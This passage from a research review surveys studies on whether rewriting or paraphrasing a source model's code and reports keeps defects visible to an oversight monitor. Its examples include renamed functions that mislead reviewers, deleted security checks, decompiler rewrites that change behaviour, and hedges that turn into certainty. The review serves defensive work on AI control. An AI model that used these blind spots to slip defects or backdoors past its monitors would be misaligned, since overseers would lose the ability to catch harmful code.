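| Wrong or inconsistent renaming | 15.3% |
| Added functionality or variables | 13.7% |
| Incomplete code | 11.3% |
| Syntax and structure | 9.7% |
| Unhandled edge cases | 9.0% |
| Wrong types | 8.7% |
| Variables out of scope | 8.0% |

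Many of these errors are easy to catch. Mechanical fixes to StarCoder2's refactorings, such as restoring deleted imports and closing brackets, raised the overall pass rate from 68.4% to 80.3%, which removed more than a third of the failures. A compiler would flag most of the errors these fixes correct.

The list has no category for evaluation order, swallowed exceptions or dropped validation, but this doesn't show that they are rare, because the researchers could classify only failures that the compiler or the tests had already caught. A deleted check usually has no effect until somebody supplies bad input, so if the tests contain no such input, the rewrite passes and never enters the sample. Studies that look for vulnerabilities directly do find deleted checks, and most of them have followed code through many rewrites in a row.

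### Why repeated rewriting makes things worse

In oversight, a rewriter could rewrite the same code repeatedly if an AI agent works on one file for many steps and the rewritten version goes back into the project each time. Each rewrite then starts from the previous one. If the rewriter deletes a check in the third round, the check stays missing even if the fourth round is perfectly faithful.

A simple model shows how the damage accumulates. Suppose a program contains a correct security check. In each round, the rewriter breaks a working check with probability *a* and restores a broken one with probability *b*. After *k* rounds, the probability that the check is broken is

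$$d_k = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-(1-a-b)^k\right).$$

If each rewrite has a 3% chance of dropping a check that is present and a 1% chance of restoring one that is missing, the probability that the check is missing is 3% after one round and 25% after ten, and it approaches 75% as the rounds continue. These numbers are invented, and real rounds aren't independent. In practice, restoration may be even less likely once the check has gone completely, because nothing in the remaining code shows that it was there.

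In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite ten C and Java programs in which tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. The model rewrote each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, which asked for better performance, more features, better security or simply better code. Nobody corrected the code between rounds. The average number of vulnerabilities per program was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. By these averages, the growth slowed in the later rounds, though Shukla and colleagues describe it as accelerating.

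GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory-allocation function in the first round of optimizing it, although the instructions for this kind of rewrite generally asked it to keep the same functionality. Bounds checks stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. In the second round of rewriting a database program, which it was told only to improve, the model removed the mechanism that keeps a user's text separate from the database command. Without that mechanism, an attacker can type in their own commands.

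In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of the same four kinds of instruction, which gave 96 chains. They counted vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known dangerous patterns without running the code. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than they started with.

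| Instruction | Chains that ended with more vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Add features | 52.8% |
| Improve the code (unspecified) | 44.5% |
| Improve performance | 38.2% |
| Improve security | 28.6% |

Even when the model was asked only to make the code more secure, more than a quarter of the chains ended up worse by this count. The exact percentages may not be reliable, because each instruction should have covered 24 chains and 28.6% of 24 isn't a whole number.

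Chen and colleagues then tested three other models, this time counting only high and critical vulnerabilities. By this measure, 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Because the measure is narrower, these figures can't show whether the models are safer than GPT-4o. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per chain changed little, rising by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano and falling slightly for the other two. So some chains lost vulnerabilities while others gained them, and rewriting didn't always make a program less secure.

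Scanners also miss defects caused by removed code. When asked to simplify a database program, a model deleted the function that validated the user's input. Semgrep reported no new problems because the remaining code matched no known dangerous pattern. In another case, when asked to improve performance, the model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that ignores every error.

To look for such losses, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review GPT-5-Nano's code before and after each chain. In 12.5% of the chains, it found more security weaknesses of this kind at the end than at the start. When the researchers used Semgrep to reject any round that added a vulnerability, Semgrep's count never rose, but Claude found more hidden weaknesses in 20.8% of the chains. If each condition covered 96 chains, these percentages correspond to 12 and 20 chains, a difference small enough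 to be chance. A system that also blocked changes to security-critical code reduced the share to 2.1%.

In all these chains, the model's task was improvement, which is looser than paraphrasing. Adding features requires new code, which can contain vulnerabilities even if the model preserves all the existing code. The performance prompts are closer to paraphrasing because the behaviour is meant to stay the same, but they still give the model a reason to remove checks that take time. A rewriter told only to change the wording has no such reason and would probably do less damage per round, though neither experiment tested that instruction. An operator can prevent errors from compounding by having the rewriter work from the source model's original every time, unless the source model builds its next version on the paraphrase.

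## How a rewrite leaves a defect out of view

A rewriter can turn a program into pseudocode or plain English, or keep the code and replace only the comments and the names of functions and variables. The monitor then judges the program partly or wholly from a description, which can omit a defect that is still in the program.

A rewrite leaves a defect out of view when it is too coarse to mention the faulty detail, or when it describes what the code seems meant to do rather than what it does. For example, the path check `path.startswith("/srv/data")` wrongly accepts `/srv/database/x`. "Validates the path before serving the file" is too coarse, because it fits both a working check and a broken one. "Accepts only files inside `/srv/data`" describes what the programmer intended, but it is false. "Accepts any path whose text begins with `/srv/data`" is faithful, and a careful reader could find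 the bug from it.

A false description is probably more dangerous than a vague one, because a monitor can notice vagueness and request more detail, but a clear, false description gives it no reason to.

### Changing a program to see whether its description changes

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) measured how often explanations of code miss a change in behaviour. They had a model explain a program in plain English, made one small change to what the program does (a mutation), and had the model explain the new version in a fresh session. A human judge then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the judge could identify the change from them.

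The mutations removed, repeated or moved a statement, altered a value, or swapped an operator. The researchers made 624 evaluations on 62 programs across three experiments. The first experiment covered 324 mutations of 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had largely written itself. Two judges independently assessed every case and agreed on 96.6%.

| Structure of the program | Mutations visible in GPT-4's explanations |
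|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multithreaded | 17.3% |

(A class groups related functions and data, and a multithreaded program does several things at once.) Program length may explain part of the drop. The programs had a median length of 60 lines where GPT-4 passed and 116 where it failed. The type of mutation and its position in the file made no significant difference overall.

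The other two experiments used 50 programs written by people, with three mutations each. GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the 150 mutations and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. GPT-5.2 missed 22, and 12 of those involved a removed, repeated or moved statement. This is worrying because a deleted security check is a removed statement.

These programs were mostly single functions, so Khatib and colleagues regard the results as a best case. Only one person judged the results, and that person had an easier job than a monitor would because they could compare the explanation of the mutated program with an explanation of the correct one. A monitor gets a single description and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

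One of the mutated programs used a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest item first. Its function `get_min` returned `self.heap[0]`, the first item. The researchers changed this to `self.heap[-1]`, the last item, and GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest item.

In another program, the researchers changed `return i` to a bare `return`, so a function for finding the root of a group returned nothing. GPT-4 explained how both versions search for the root but left out what they return. The description was too coarse to show the bug, although nothing in it directly contradicted the code.

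### Names, labels and textbook patterns

When GPT-4 described intended behaviour in place of actual behaviour, the code usually contained something that pointed to the intention.

| Likely cue | What the mutated code did | GPT-4's description |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | `get_min` returned the last item | It returns the smallest item |
| Textbook algorithm | A merge sort no longer advanced one of its counters | It advances the counter |
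| Textbook algorithm | A hash table multiplied its size by its capacity | It divides size by capacity |
| Text in the output | The program printed each customer's cart after the label "Wallet: " | It prints wallet balances |

The researchers interpret the errors as responses to these cues, but the experiment doesn't separate one cue from another. `get_min`, for example, has a suggestive name and also belongs to a standard data structure. The errors resemble silent repairs, in which the model also tends towards the usual code, except that here it describes the program as if it were correct and leaves the bug in place.

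Familiarity with an algorithm sometimes helps a model notice a defect. When the researchers changed a merge sort to split its list at one third instead of one half, GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and gave the correct line.

The same errors turn up when models summarize code that nobody has tampered with. In *ETF* (2024), Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues collected 411 summaries of real Java code, written by seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Java experts checked each summary's descriptions of entities such as variables and functions. They found at least one false claim in 130 summaries (31.6%), though only 3% of the individual descriptions were wrong.

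Maharaj and colleagues sorted the errors by cause. Complex code accounted for 52.1%, including a case in which CodeLlama-7B gave the wrong condition for returning a broken database connection. Misleading names accounted for 13.2%. Most of the rest came from gaps in the model's knowledge, as when Granite-20B described a check for missing results that the code didn't contain. A smaller number came from comments and log messages. The categories overlap, because a model that doesn't know a library has to rely mostly on the library's names.

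In one example of a misleading name, the function `getJobID` takes a job's name and always returns −1. Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job. A monitor reading that description would believe the unfinished stub was a working feature.

Comments mislead models in a similar way. Llama3-70B misdescribed the input a function expects because it relied on an old pattern left in a comment. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o traced a short function step by step to the right result, then answered as though a false comment in the code were true. If the source model writes the comments, a rewriter that relies on them will pass their errors on to the monitor.

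Even an accurate description can make a bug look deliberate. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested repair models on buggy code with comments generated from that same code. The comments didn't help and sometimes made repair harder, because they reinforced the faulty behaviour. Khatib and colleagues similarly found that both GPT models often detected a mutation but described the new behaviour as if it were intended.

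### Renaming can hide a defect without changing the program

Consistently renaming a program's own variables and functions can change what a reader concludes about the program, even though it normally behaves the same. The rewrite meets the definition of fidelity for code, and comparing outputs will not reveal a difference.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in working code with either placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` or names from an unrelated function. They then asked models to choose between a description of the real code and a description of the function that supplied the names, so guessing would score 50%.

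| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from an unrelated function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models performed almost as well when the names carried no information, so their errors in the last column came from relying on the wrong names. In a separate test of summaries, replacing the function's name harmed the results more than replacing the name of a parameter or variable, even though the function's name usually appeared only once. Warning the models that names might be unreliable and showing them examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

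Misleading names made no significant difference compared with the original ones when Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's type and the surrounding code determined it. Names seem to matter most when a model has to judge what a piece of code is for.

This experiment used randomly chosen names, but a rewriter is more likely to name a function after what the function seems meant to do, which is the error in the `get_min` example. If the rewriter renamed the broken path check from `prefix_matches` to `is_inside_data_dir`, the new name could mislead the monitor even with the full code in view.

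Accurate or neutral names can also hide a defect, because some bugs are visible only as a mismatch between a name and its use. *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) presents a tool that finds such bugs in C and C++, including a real call to `kill` with its arguments reversed. `kill` sends a signal to a process and expects the process's ID first, so a reader can see that `kill(sig, pid)` is wrong. Renaming the variables to `a` and `b` would hide the error. So would naming each variable after the argument expected in its position, which would produce `kill(pid, sig)`. That call looks correct but still sends the wrong signal to the wrong process. *DeepBugs* (2018) reports similar mistakes in JavaScript, where variables have no declared types and names are often the only clue.

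Removing names also makes it harder to tell what a program is for. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had GPT-4o summarize a Minesweeper game. With the names obscured, its summary no longer identified the game and instead described updates to a grid line by line. Across a set of such classes, the score for its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, with GPT-4o also doing the scoring. On programming-contest solutions, where names are short and the algorithm is recognizable, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. A line-by-line description might well preserve a faulty detail, but the monitor would have to recognize the fault without knowing what the program was supposed to do.

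### How much detail a description needs

A sufficiently detailed description can keep most bugs visible. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translated Python programs into structured English, mostly by fixed rules that preserve the order of steps and the flow of data. Two experienced programmers then checked the English for each known bug. They judged that 156 of 191 bugs were recognizable in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 169 of 203 in code by Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the remaining bugs depended on details of Python, such as the meaning of a library function's arguments or its side effects.

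The programmers also had the task, the tests and the error messages, so these figures show which bugs a reader could find in principle. A monitor without these would find fewer. This much detail also preserves more of the source model's choices, which works against the purpose of rewriting.

Ordinary summaries lose far more. In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), Twist and Zhang had eight models describe 164 short functions in English, each with an inserted bug, and then write new code from the descriptions, a procedure similar to that of Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, between 26% and 45% of the new functions passed their tests. In many of those cases the summary had presumably omitted the bug, although a model could also have corrected it while writing the code.

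Asking the models to infer the expected functionality barely changed the average pass rate, which was 38% with either prompt. This suggests that a plain summary already leans towards what the programmer intended. When Twist and Zhang told the models that the code contained a bug, the rate rose to between 52% and 65%. That is an improvement for repair but ambiguous for oversight, because a summary can lead to working code either by pointing out the bug or by describing the corrected function without mentioning the bug, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish the two.

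People don't reliably compensate for missing detail. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers whether model-written statements about a function's result were correct. They were right 54.3% of the time when the accompanying comment was incomplete and 62.7% of the time with no comment, a difference that could be due to chance. With incomplete comments, they were significantly less accurate than with exact ones, yet more confident than with no comment.

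### What a less capable rewriter would miss

A monitor that reads only a description of the code depends on how well the rewriter understood it. GPT-4's explanations failed to reveal 76 of 150 mutations, while GPT-5.2's failed to reveal 22 of the same 150. If GPT-4 were the rewriter and GPT-5.2 the monitor, the monitor would miss many changes that it could have described correctly from the code itself.

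The 49.3% figure isn't a forecast for a trusted model in 2026, which may be considerably better than GPT-4. Weaker models still tend to make more errors, though not always. Maharaj and colleagues checked the code entities mentioned in summaries against the code. The share they couldn't match was lower for the larger Llama 3 model (8.7%, against 12.8% for the smaller one) and the larger Granite model, but slightly higher for the larger CodeLlama.

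A capable rewriter may also point out the defect. More than 48% of the GPT-5.2 explanations that revealed a mutation used words such as "bug" or "incorrect". But most of these programs follow standard algorithms, so mistakes stand out. When a strong source model writes something unusual, a weaker rewriter has no standard version to compare it with and may describe the most similar standard algorithm instead.

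GPT-4's explanations did worst on long programs with many interacting parts, where they revealed fewer than one mutation in five. Khatib and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.2 on these programs. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on one sample from each level of complexity and saw the same kinds of failure. It is a lighter model, closer to what an operator might use as a rewriter.

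## Evidence from rewritten decompiled programs

People who analyse software for security flaws often have only the compiled program, called the binary. A decompiler turns it back into something like source code. The result is hard to read, so analysts may ask a language model to tidy it. They then read the tidied code, although the computer runs the original binary.

Using a language model to tidy decompiled code is the closest measured parallel to a monitor reading a paraphrase. The binary is what runs, but the analyst judges the model's rewritten code. If the model changes what the code does, the analyst is studying a different program from the one that runs.

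### What the model has to fill in

Compilation discards much of what makes code readable, including variable types and the structure of loops and conditions, as Abusabha and Hwang (2026) explain in their survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*. Traditional decompilers, such as the open-source Ghidra and the commercial Hex-Rays, reconstruct what they can by fixed rules and leave visible placeholders for the rest. Hex-Rays might produce this, for example:

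`*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`

The line means "the four bytes stored 40 bytes after the address `a1`". The placeholder `_DWORD` gives only the size of the data, not its purpose. A language model might rewrite the line as `user->login_count`, which is much easier to read. But the binary contains neither name, so the model has guessed both.

### Running the rewrite against the original

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) measures how often decompiled code behaves differently from the original. Its framework, Decompile-Diverge, takes the original source code of a single function and builds a driver, a small program that feeds inputs to that function. A fuzzer then generates inputs that reach as much of the function as possible. The framework substitutes the decompiled version and runs it on the same inputs. It compares the return values, the data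 each version writes and the program's global variables, and it checks for crashes and endless loops.

The researchers tested 300 functions from open-source C libraries, 291 of which they could score, and 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Half of the library functions had 23 lines or fewer. The fuzzer's inputs reached 90% of the lines in the library functions and 84% in the vulnerable ones. Two versions of a function that match on all these inputs could still differ on another, so the true rate of changed behaviour may be higher than the measured rate.

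The table shows the two traditional decompilers and four systems that use a language model to rewrite their output. LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile are models trained for decompilation, and GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model. DeGPT-Qwen uses another general-purpose model, Qwen3.6, to edit Ghidra's output in place.

| System | Rewrites output from | Library functions that compiled | Matched the original | Behaved differently | Vulnerable functions that lost the known crash |
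|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | – | 75% | 74% | 1% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | – | 81% | 78% | 3% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra | 90% | 62% | 28% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% | 9% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% | 9% | 3% |
| DeGPT-Qwen | Ghidra | 74% | 69% | 5% | 0% |

Compared with Ghidra, LLM4Decompile raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original fell from 74% to 62%. Someone who checked only whether the code compiles would conclude that LLM4Decompile had improved on Ghidra.

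The function-by-function comparison is more relevant to paraphrasing, because a source model's code usually compiles already, so rewriting can harm it more than help it. Ghidra's version matched the original for 214 functions. For 77 of these (36%), LLM4Decompile's rewrite either behaved differently or no longer compiled. The rewrite matched the original for 42 functions where Ghidra's version did not, mostly because Ghidra's version hadn't compiled.

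### A function that passes all ten tests

Researchers often judge decompilers by whether the decompiled code passes a benchmark's tests. On established benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that 4.9% of the decompiled functions that passed every supplied test still behaved differently on inputs generated by a fuzzer. About three-quarters of these gave a different output without crashing. The 4.9% rate is close to the 7% implied by Dristi and Dwyer's refactoring results, although the tasks differ.

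One example is `decode6`, which converts a position in a list, *v*, into coordinates *x* and *y* on a grid of width *w* and height *h*. The grid consists of vertical bands six columns wide, except that the last band can have a different width. The function first works out the band number *b* and that band's width *D*. It then calculates

$$r = v - 6hb, \qquad x = 6b + (r \bmod D), \qquad y = h - 1 - \lfloor r/D \rfloor.$$

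SK2Decompile's version used a single variable for both the fixed number 6 and the changeable width *D*. In effect, it calculated

$$r = v - Dhb, \qquad x = Db + (r \bmod D), \qquad y = h - 1 - \lfloor r/D \rfloor.$$

In every band except the last, *D* is 6 and the two versions agree. All ten supplied tests used those bands. With *v* = 100, *w* = 16 and *h* = 8, the position falls in the last band, which is four columns wide:

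| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 2 | 2 |
| *D* | 4 | 4 |
| *r* | 100 − 6 × 8 × 2 = 4 | 100 − 4 × 8 × 2 = 36 |
| *x* | 6 × 2 + 0 = 12 | 4 × 2 + 0 = 8 |
| *y* | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

The rewrite places the point in row −2, outside the grid. It matched the original on 70 of 100 generated inputs.

LLM4Decompile's rewrite of the same function contains a subtler mistake. To check for the last band, the original divides *v* by 6*h* and compares the result with *L*, the number of the last band. The rewrite instead checks whether *v* is at least 6*hL*. The two tests are mathematically equivalent for positive numbers, but signed 64-bit integers cannot exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. With a width of 10¹⁰ and a height of 10⁹, the product is about 10¹⁹, so it wraps round to a negative number and the function wrongly chooses the last band. This version also passed all ten tests but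 matched the original on 66 of the 100 inputs. The unedited output of both Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100.

A reviewer who reads only LLM4Decompile's version would probably see nothing wrong, since multiplying out a division is an ordinary simplification.

### Known crashes that disappear

For each vulnerable function, Liu and colleagues had an input that crashed the original. LLM4Decompile's version no longer crashed on that input for 25 of the 287 functions (8.7%, 95% confidence interval 6.0% to 12.5%). Only 183 of its versions compiled, so the crash disappeared in 14% of the versions that could run.

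Ghidra's own output lost no crashes, but only 85 of its versions compiled. At LLM4Decompile's rate, about 12 of those 85 would have lost the crash, so the smaller sample alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the functions that Ghidra can turn into compilable code may be easier ones. Hex-Rays lost three crashes, which the researchers trace to errors in how it stepped through memory and to code whose behaviour C leaves undefined.

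If a crash disappears in the rewritten program, the model may have silently repaired the flaw, for instance by adding a check that the binary lacks. The flaw may also remain but no longer be triggered by that particular input. Liu and colleagues link the lost crashes to changed constants, added checks and variables of the wrong size.

A rewriter can hide a flaw by changing the size of a variable. In an invented example, a program adds two lengths and stores the sum in two bytes, which can hold at most 65,535. If both lengths are 40,000, the stored sum is 14,464 instead of 80,000, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Ghidra would show the variable's type as `undefined2`, where the 2 is the size in bytes. If the rewriter replaces this type with `int`, which is normally four bytes, the sum comes out right and the flaw disappears from the code the analyst reads,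 but it remains in the binary.

A rewrite can also keep the crash but change other behavior. In 10 of LLM4Decompile's 183 compiled versions, the known input still caused a crash, but an output or global variable differed from the original. A test for the crash alone would have passed all 10.

### Confident inventions in place of visible unknowns

Liu and colleagues propose that rewriting changes behaviour because the model replaces placeholders, which mark what the decompiler couldn't determine, with guesses stated as fact. To write ordinary C, the model has to choose a type, a field name or a function to call, and a wrong choice looks the same as a right one.

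Among the four rewriters, those that removed more placeholders also changed behaviour more often:

| Rewriter | Placeholders removed, all test sets | Compiled library functions that behaved differently |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 98% | 31% |
| SK2Decompile | 98% | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 10% |
| DeGPT-Qwen | 16% | 7% |

The pattern also holds within each system's output. Across all systems, 53% of the compiled library functions that contained an invented field, type or called function behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. For the vulnerable functions, the figures were 59% and 31%.

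These comparisons don't prove that the inventions caused the changes. A difficult function with many unusual types gives a model more to invent and more to get wrong. The gap remained when the researchers compared functions of similar length, but they say difficulty could still explain part of it. "Invented" is also a broad label. When the researchers inspected a sample by hand, only 12% of the flagged names referred to something that didn't exist. The rest were new names or substitutes for real things, such as a standard library function in place of the project's own.

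DeGPT-Qwen's results suggest that a model can avoid most of the damage by changing less. It lost none of the known crashes, but the sample was only about 86 compiled versions, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3%. After its edits, 5% of the library functions still behaved differently, compared with 1% for Ghidra's unedited output.

In-place editing may not be the only reason for DeGPT-Qwen's good results, because the system also uses a different model from the others. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review and large-scale test of decompilation with language models, also describes how DeGPT checks each proposed edit by calculating the code's meaning before accepting it.

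### Weaker models in a larger benchmark

Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *DecompileBench*, with 23,400 functions from 130 real programs. They inserted each decompiled function into its original program and ran the whole program on stored inputs. A function passed if every condition in the program was true and false as many times as in the original program. This check can miss a wrong value that doesn't affect any condition.

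Several general-purpose models rewrote Hex-Rays output for this test:

| System | Compiled | Passed the behaviour check | Passed, as a share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays, unedited | 58.3% | 41.8% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 34.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.3% | 32.9% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.2% | 29.6% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2% | 25.4% | 44% |

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, produced the most code that compiled but the least that passed the behaviour check. In one case it renamed a call from `xmlSAX2ErrMemory()` to `handle_xml_memory_error()`. The new name is clearer, but no function has that name. The compiler gave only a warning, and the program failed when it ran.

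According to the paper's abstract, language-model methods were 52.2% less correct than commercial tools. That figure matches the result for MLM, a specialized model that scored much higher than Hex-Rays on readability. GPT-4o was 17% less correct. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the difference between them is more informative than the rates.

Kohli and colleagues found a similar effect of size in newer models. They tested Gemma 4 models with 12 and 31 billion parameters and Qwen3.8 with 27 billion, and the larger models recovered a program's behaviour better. Sending compiler errors back to the model also helped. Having a model also review the code mainly improved readability, so an operator who adds a reviewing model to a weak rewriter might get clearer code that is no more faithful.

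### Corrections marked as fixed

A rewriter could also label its changes so that a monitor can inspect them. In *FidelityGPT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that looks for places where decompiled code seems to distort the original, corrects them and marks each changed line as fixed. They report a fix rate of 94% on 620 functions, but only 64% by a stricter measure that leaves out renamed variables and simple type changes. Because of these exclusions, the gap between the two rates doesn't mean that 30% of the fixes were wrong.

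About 17% of the lines that the system flagged as distorted were not actually distorted. When the system "corrects" such a line, it can change what the code does and still mark the line as fixed, as one of the paper's examples shows. Zhou and colleagues also note that the repaired code often can't be compiled, so nobody can run it to check whether the corrections preserved its behaviour.

### Readable output from scrambled input

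Rewritten code can look equally convincing whether or not the input made sense. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 tidy Ghidra's output for 45 short functions. Twenty were new, so the model couldn't have seen them in training. Asjad then scrambled the placeholder names at random, so a loop might set one variable, test a second and increment a third.

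The scrambling had no detectable effect on how closely the model's names resembled the original programmer's. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same result. A judge model rated the output from scrambled code almost as readable as the output from unscrambled code, so a reader would have had no sign that the input was damaged.

The experiment was small, so it could have missed an effect more than half the size of the improvement in naming. The scrambled code also kept its arithmetic, comparisons and overall structure, and the models may have worked out the names from those. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that code is faithful because it is readable.

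Asjad also reports several measurement failures that could affect other studies of rewriting. In the first correctness test, Claude's versions appeared to pass about 20 percentage points less often than Ghidra's because of faults in the test software. It couldn't connect functions the model had renamed, misread some of the comments the model had added, and failed on stray formatting marks. The prompt had asked for the new names and comments, so some rewrites failed because the model had followed instructions. After the corrections, 77 of 125 Ghidra versions and 75 of 125 rewrites passed. This result is encouraging for a recent model working on short functions, though each function had only its own self-test to pass.

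The other failures affected the measuring tools and the comparisons:

- The judge model rated the improvement in usefulness 2.8 times as large as a human rater did. Both preferred the rewritten code, but the judge gave the original much lower marks. Only one person took part, rating 20 pairs.
- A tool for checking whether two programs are equivalent matched all six instructions of a short loop in its unoptimized form and none in its optimized form, although both versions were correct.
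- The first attempt at scrambling only renamed the variables consistently, which left the logic intact. A separate error in the baseline made a real improvement in naming look like chance.
- Repeating part of the experiment with identical inputs led to the same conclusions, but the smallest effect it could detect grew from 0.039 to 0.056 on the naming scale.

Decompile-Diverge is partly protected from the first kind of error because it counts changed behaviour only in code that compiles. If a renamed function prevents the code from linking, the share of matching functions falls but the number that behave differently doesn't rise.

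### How analysts use the rewrites

The best evidence about human readers comes from Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), who observed 48 people, half novices and half experts, for a total of 109 hours in *Decompiling the Synergy*. Each person analysed two specially written programs, with a language model's help on one of them, chosen at random. The model could summarize a function, rename its variables or point out possible vulnerabilities. The model was GPT-4o by default, according to the survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025).

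Novices understood about 98% more with the model's help, which brought them close to the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and the model's false claims sometimes harmed their work, notably when looking for vulnerabilities. Most of the names, comments and types the model recovered were unhelpful. Its answers were also worse on large or unfamiliar code.

The participants could see the decompiled code as well as the model's version, so they could notice mistakes that a monitor with only the paraphrase would miss. The researchers also recruited mostly through personal and professional contacts and relied on self-reported expertise. The study shows that helping people understand a program doesn't necessarily help them find its flaws, but it doesn't measure how often a faulty rewrite leads someone to approve a dangerous program.

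### How far the results apply to paraphrasing

Decompiled code has already lost most of its names and many of its types, so the rewriter has to guess them. When a rewriter paraphrases a source model's code, the input includes the real names and types. The rewriter therefore has less to guess, and its error rate should be lower than LLM4Decompile's.

The rewriters' task also differed from paraphrasing, since they weren't asked to preserve a program's behaviour while changing its wording. LLM4Decompile was trained to produce text that resembles the original source code, with no separate reward for matching its behaviour. A general-purpose model clearly instructed to preserve behaviour might do better, as GLM-5.2 and DeGPT-Qwen did. But paraphrasing, unlike tidying, requires the rewriter to replace wording that was already clear.

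The vulnerabilities were accidental and public, and many already had published fixes. A model may have seen the corrected function in training, which would make the crash more likely to disappear. A new backdoor written by a source model would have no published fix to copy. The tests also covered C functions one at a time, so they can't show what happens when a rewriter changes several parts of a program that depend on each other.

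## Losses in rewritten technical text, and how to check for them

A source model also writes plans, bug reports and explanations. Unlike code, these can't be run to test whether a paraphrase has changed their meaning. A single short word often sets a claim's condition, quantity or degree of certainty, and a rewriter can change that word without making the sentence sound wrong.

### One sentence, five ways to damage it

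Suppose the source model reports a flaw in a web server:

"The server does not reject headers over 64 KB unless strict mode is on, which may let a request overflow the buffer."

A header is the part of a request that describes the request, and the buffer is the memory reserved for the header. The table shows how a small change to each part of this invented sentence could mislead a monitor.

| Part | Original | Damaged version | What the monitor would wrongly believe |
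|---|---|---|---|
| Number | over 64 KB | over 640 KB | A 100 KB header is harmless |
| Unit | 64 KB | 64 MB | Only enormous headers cause trouble |
| Condition | unless strict mode is on | left out | Strict mode has the flaw too |
| Negation | does not reject | rejects | The flaw is in strict mode, not the default mode |
| Hedge | may let a request overflow | lets a request overflow | Somebody has confirmed the overflow |

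A worse paraphrase leaves the number and unit unchanged: "In strict mode, the server rejects headers over 64 KB, which prevents buffer overflows." The first half follows from the original, but the paraphrase omits the default mode, where the flaw is, and adds the claim that strict mode prevents overflows. As a result, the monitor reads about a safety feature instead of the vulnerability that the source model reported.

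### When "may" becomes "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often rewriting changes how certain a text sounds. They used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they expressed doubt. Five models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the findings as newspaper reports and the radiology sentences in simple language for patients.

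GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as unchanged if its two answers conflicted. The table shows the share of rewrites that sounded more certain or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
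|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

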